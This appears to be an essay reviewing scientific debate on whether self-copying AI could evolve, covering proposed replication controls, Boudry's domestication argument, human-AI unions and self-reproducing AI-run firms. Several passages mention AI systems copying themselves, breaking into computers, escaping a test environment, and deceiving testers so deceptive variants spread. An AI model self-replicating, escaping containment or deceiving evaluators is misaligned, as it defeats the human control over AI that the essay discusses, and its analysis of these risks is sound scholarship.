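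Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose three guardrails: restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control bring no advantage. According to their press release, human control over reproduction must be central and complete. *Robot Evolution* proposes similar control for robots, which could reproduce only in a central facility that limits their number, tests them and can shut reproduction down.

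Regulators would need to know when to apply such controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would check an AI system for five things:

- creation of new copies without human help
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist from one version to the next
- ways of changing them
- pressures that favour some versions, such as rewards, markets or evasion
- access to outside resources, such as cloud computers

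They would also require developers to record the descent of each version, and would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised.

### Domesticated or feral

Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 that today's AI is domesticated rather than feral. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the benchmarks used to select which agents become parents. Companies, customers and regulators also favour AI that is obedient and helpful. Boudry agrees that blind selection could produce selfish AI, but only if AI systems reproduced without human supervision.

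Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that control is already dispersed. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all apply their own criteria. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops without a common plan, and their varied aims made it less likely that all breeds would develop in the same direction. An AI that someone breeds to attack computers may do great harm, but the harm comes from that person's purpose.

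Why a model spreads matters more than the number of breeders. People are still selecting a model that spreads because hackers find it useful, but not one that spreads because it survives attempts to delete it, even if a hacker released it. The same program could move from one case to the other without any change in its code.

Farmers have bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which have little to do with how easy the animals are to control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make control harder. Boudry disputes this, pointing out that chess computers have far surpassed people at chess without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes and runs code can act on the computers that contain it.

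Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which AI systems broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

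Copying alone does not start evolution. Exact copies of a model's weights do not vary, so evolution would require changes to the weights, instructions or memory that later copies inherit. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite no case in which variants of an AI system competed over many generations outside human control. A commenter on Boudry's later essay mentions an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape is a loss of control, but it would be evolution only if the agents had left descendants that varied.

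In that essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that an AI model has no interests that deception could serve. Deception can help an animal survive or reproduce, but whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies. He also observes that for millennia dog breeders judged dogs only by appearance and behaviour. His argument about deception holds where developers notice deceptive behaviour and train against it. It fails if a model deceives its testers, because they may then release the model and build later versions from it, in which case deception would have helped it spread.

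The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he thinks some will probably go feral eventually. After that, he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, and an AI population that could obtain electricity and computers without people would not need people. Boudry himself mentions early humans as an exception among predators, because they hunted several large animals to extinction.

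### A new level or a new competitor

In the press release, Szathmáry warns of a new "major transition" in which evolvable AI would replace or at least dominate humans. This fits the older definition of a transition, a change in how organisms store and transmit information. It does not fit the narrower definition, the formation of a new individual from existing ones, because people and AI systems would not become parts of a new individual.

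Rainey compares the replacement of one human society by another to the replacement of red squirrels by grey ones in Britain. The comparison also fits an AI population that displaces people. Self-copying agents would be a new kind of evolving entity, but at first there would be no level above them, so their conflict with people would be competition or parasitism rather than a conflict between part and whole.

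A new level of individual would arise if AI agents came to reproduce only as groups, or if they formed lasting unions with something else. Rainey has examined unions between AI agents and people.

### Three routes to a human-AI individual

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey asks what happens when a lineage itself produces the component it later unites with, as humans have produced AI. He describes three routes and calls the analysis speculative.

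| | AI that developers keep updating | AI that copies itself | AI that children inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI continues | One system persists and changes | It has its own descendants | People copy it from parents' devices to their children's |
| Whether human-AI pairs have offspring | No | Yes, if the partners become reliably linked | Yes |
| Closest biological parallel | An ecological scaffold | A symbiosis between species | A symbiont that parents pass to their young |
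| What exists now | Language models that developers retrain | Self-copying in experiments | Parents who hand down phones, apps and subscriptions |

AI that persists without copying itself can still affect human evolution, for example by influencing who meets whom. It would come closer to a major evolutionary transition if institutions let people reproduce only together with a particular AI system. Self-copying AI could form partnerships with people, but its interests might diverge from theirs, so the partnership would need sanctions or a choice of partners, as other symbioses do.

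Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate. It needs only a rule that every child receives a device with a copy of what the parents' AI has learned, and no change to human biology. Person-AI pairs would then vary, have offspring and pass on traits of both partners. People could hand down hammers under a similar rule, but a hammer does not learn from its owner or respond to what the owner does.

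Rainey suggests, by analogy with mitochondria, that AI should probably pass to children from only one parent. This could recreate the mother's curse. If only mothers passed on their AI, selection would do little to remove a version that reduced how many children their sons had.

Software updates are a greater obstacle. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, while a company can change the software on all its devices overnight. If every device receives the same update, the pairs no longer differ in their AI, so selection between pairs cannot favor one AI over another. Rainey doubts that inherited information could be free of outside influence, but mainly discusses the danger of manipulation by political or religious groups.

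### Humans in the place of mitochondria

Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the comparison with symbiosis in a 2025 opinion piece in PNAS. When two microbes united to form the eukaryotic cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which took over regulation, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in a human-AI individual might supply energy and reproduction while AI became the centre for information. The Santa Fe Institute quotes the PNAS piece as suggesting that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

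The signs Rainey and Hochberg cite are real but modest. AI already influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People train AI, which then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. Hochberg says that such a transition would not necessarily be a threat, since in many earlier ones the parts lost their autonomy but the result was a more stable form of organization.

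The comparison with mitochondria shows that the partner that begins a union need not end up in control, but it is less useful as a forecast. People can still live and have children without AI, so human-AI pairs lack the mutual dependence that separates a transition from a close partnership. If these pairs reproduced through people, people would also keep a power that mitochondria have largely lost, since the nucleus now holds most of the genes needed to make new mitochondria. Subordination would not end the conflict either. Mitochondria have few genes left, but some of those genes still make plants male-sterile.

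Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human-AI pair could evolve as a unit without having a single mind, which would require further organization.

### Firms that found firms

Unions of people and AI could also be companies. Firms vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce. In a short conference abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring an organization's structure.

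AI could reduce that cost. A firm might store its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in AI systems. Someone could then copy those systems to a new place and hire people to work with them, and the new firm would resemble the old one. Rainey makes the same proposal and thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about businesses, so the two accounts are not independent. Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary, and neither author reports a firm that has reproduced this way.

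Four things would have to hold.

| Condition | What people can observe now | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Firms have different routines | Firms that rely on AI will stay different from one another |
| Copying | People can copy an agent's code, instructions and memory exactly | Firms will found other firms often and cheaply |
| Heredity | Routines pass to new branches, and also to competitors | New firms will resemble their parent more than they resemble other firms |
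| Success that depends on the whole | Firms that run out of money close | Firms whose parts work well together will leave more descendants |

A tax-advice firm might have 20 employees and 100 AI agents. Its agents may run on the same commercial model as its rivals' agents, so variation between the firms would have to come from the agents' instructions, their records of past cases and the division of work. If one developer supplied those as well, all the firms might become nearly identical.

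To reproduce, a firm would have to create another firm that could survive the parent's failure and found firms of its own. Opening a second office that shares the parent's budget and management would be growth, not reproduction, like a new trunk on an aspen's roots. Replacing a firm's old systems with new ones would not count either, because it would not increase the number of firms.

Copying software exactly does not guarantee heredity, because the new firm has different employees and customers, who may change how it works. Similarly, a small sample of red and green bacteria could start a new community with the wrong colour. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) likens a firm's routines to genes but points out that organizations also pass knowledge to one another. If every rival soon adopts the tax firm's best routine, the routine spreads without giving the firm's descendants any advantage.

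A firm's number of descendants must also depend on how well it works as a whole. Schönfeldt notes that an organization without enough resources cannot replicate. But if investors copy whichever firm is most fashionable, or copy only its best agent into other companies, selection does not favour firms whose parts work well together.

Harré uses a version of the Price equation to separate these effects. One term measures selection between firms, and others measure selection among the employees and among the AI agents inside each firm. Further terms measure how the success of employees varies with the performance of AI agents, and vice versa. This helps keep track of the levels, but the result depends on what counts as success. If success means growth in a firm's size or influence, the equation can show selection between firms that never reproduce.

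### What conflicts a self-copying firm would have

No one has observed conflict inside such a firm, so what follows is an inference from the biological cases. The AI agents would have descendants, and what they could gain at the firm's expense would depend on how they reached new firms.

Suppose that a tenth of the tax firm's agents start extra copies of themselves even when there is no work for them, and that this doubles the ratio of wasteful agents to others over a firm's lifetime. If each new firm starts with a copy of all its parent's agents, wasteful agents make up 18% of the total after one generation of firms, 31% after two and 47% after three.

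A bottleneck would change this. Suppose each new firm starts from one randomly chosen agent, and copies of that agent fill every post with different instructions. After the first generation, 18% of new firms have only wasteful agents and the rest have none, so wasteful agents have no thrifty colleagues to outcompete. If wasteful firms start half as many new firms as thrifty ones do, their share falls to 10%, then 5%, then 3% over the next three generations. Changes could still arise within a firm, as mutations do within a body, but each new firm would again start from a single agent.

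If firms that copied themselves also traded agents, an agent could spread by appealing to buyers while neglecting its current employer. It could also outlast the firm, as the Cape honeybee clone outlasts the colonies it enters. An agent that helped choose the agents for a new firm could favour copies of itself, like a meiotic driver. If someone outside the firm chose them by a fixed rule, agents would lose that opportunity, as most genes do under fair meiosis.

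Rainey expects that firms would select, train or retain employees according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. This could reduce open disagreement, but the conflict of interest would remain because employees would still want better pay, more free time or more say in decisions. Schönfeldt suggests that membership would increase the evolutionary fitness of both humans and AI agents. That could be true of agents if successful firms made more copies of them. But employees would receive a salary rather than offspring, and whether they had children would not depend on whether the firm had descendants. Employees would therefore not be parts of the firm in the way that cells are parts of a body, however much autonomy they lost at work.

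Owners could also lose out. Suppose one firm pays all its profit to its owners, while another pays out half and spends the rest on founding a new firm every five years. If each descendant does the same, there are 16 firms of the second kind after 20 years. If other people own the new firms, the original owners have received only half the profit they could have. Selection between firms favours firms that found more firms, whether or not this benefits any one firm's owners, employees or customers.

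For now, owners can refuse to found another firm, which makes this a breeder scenario in Müller and colleagues' terms. It would become an ecosystem scenario if AI systems could raise money, set up companies and hire people without anyone's approval. Governments and investors can limit the reproduction of firms because founding a company usually requires registration and investment. They would not have this control over a program spreading from computer to computer.
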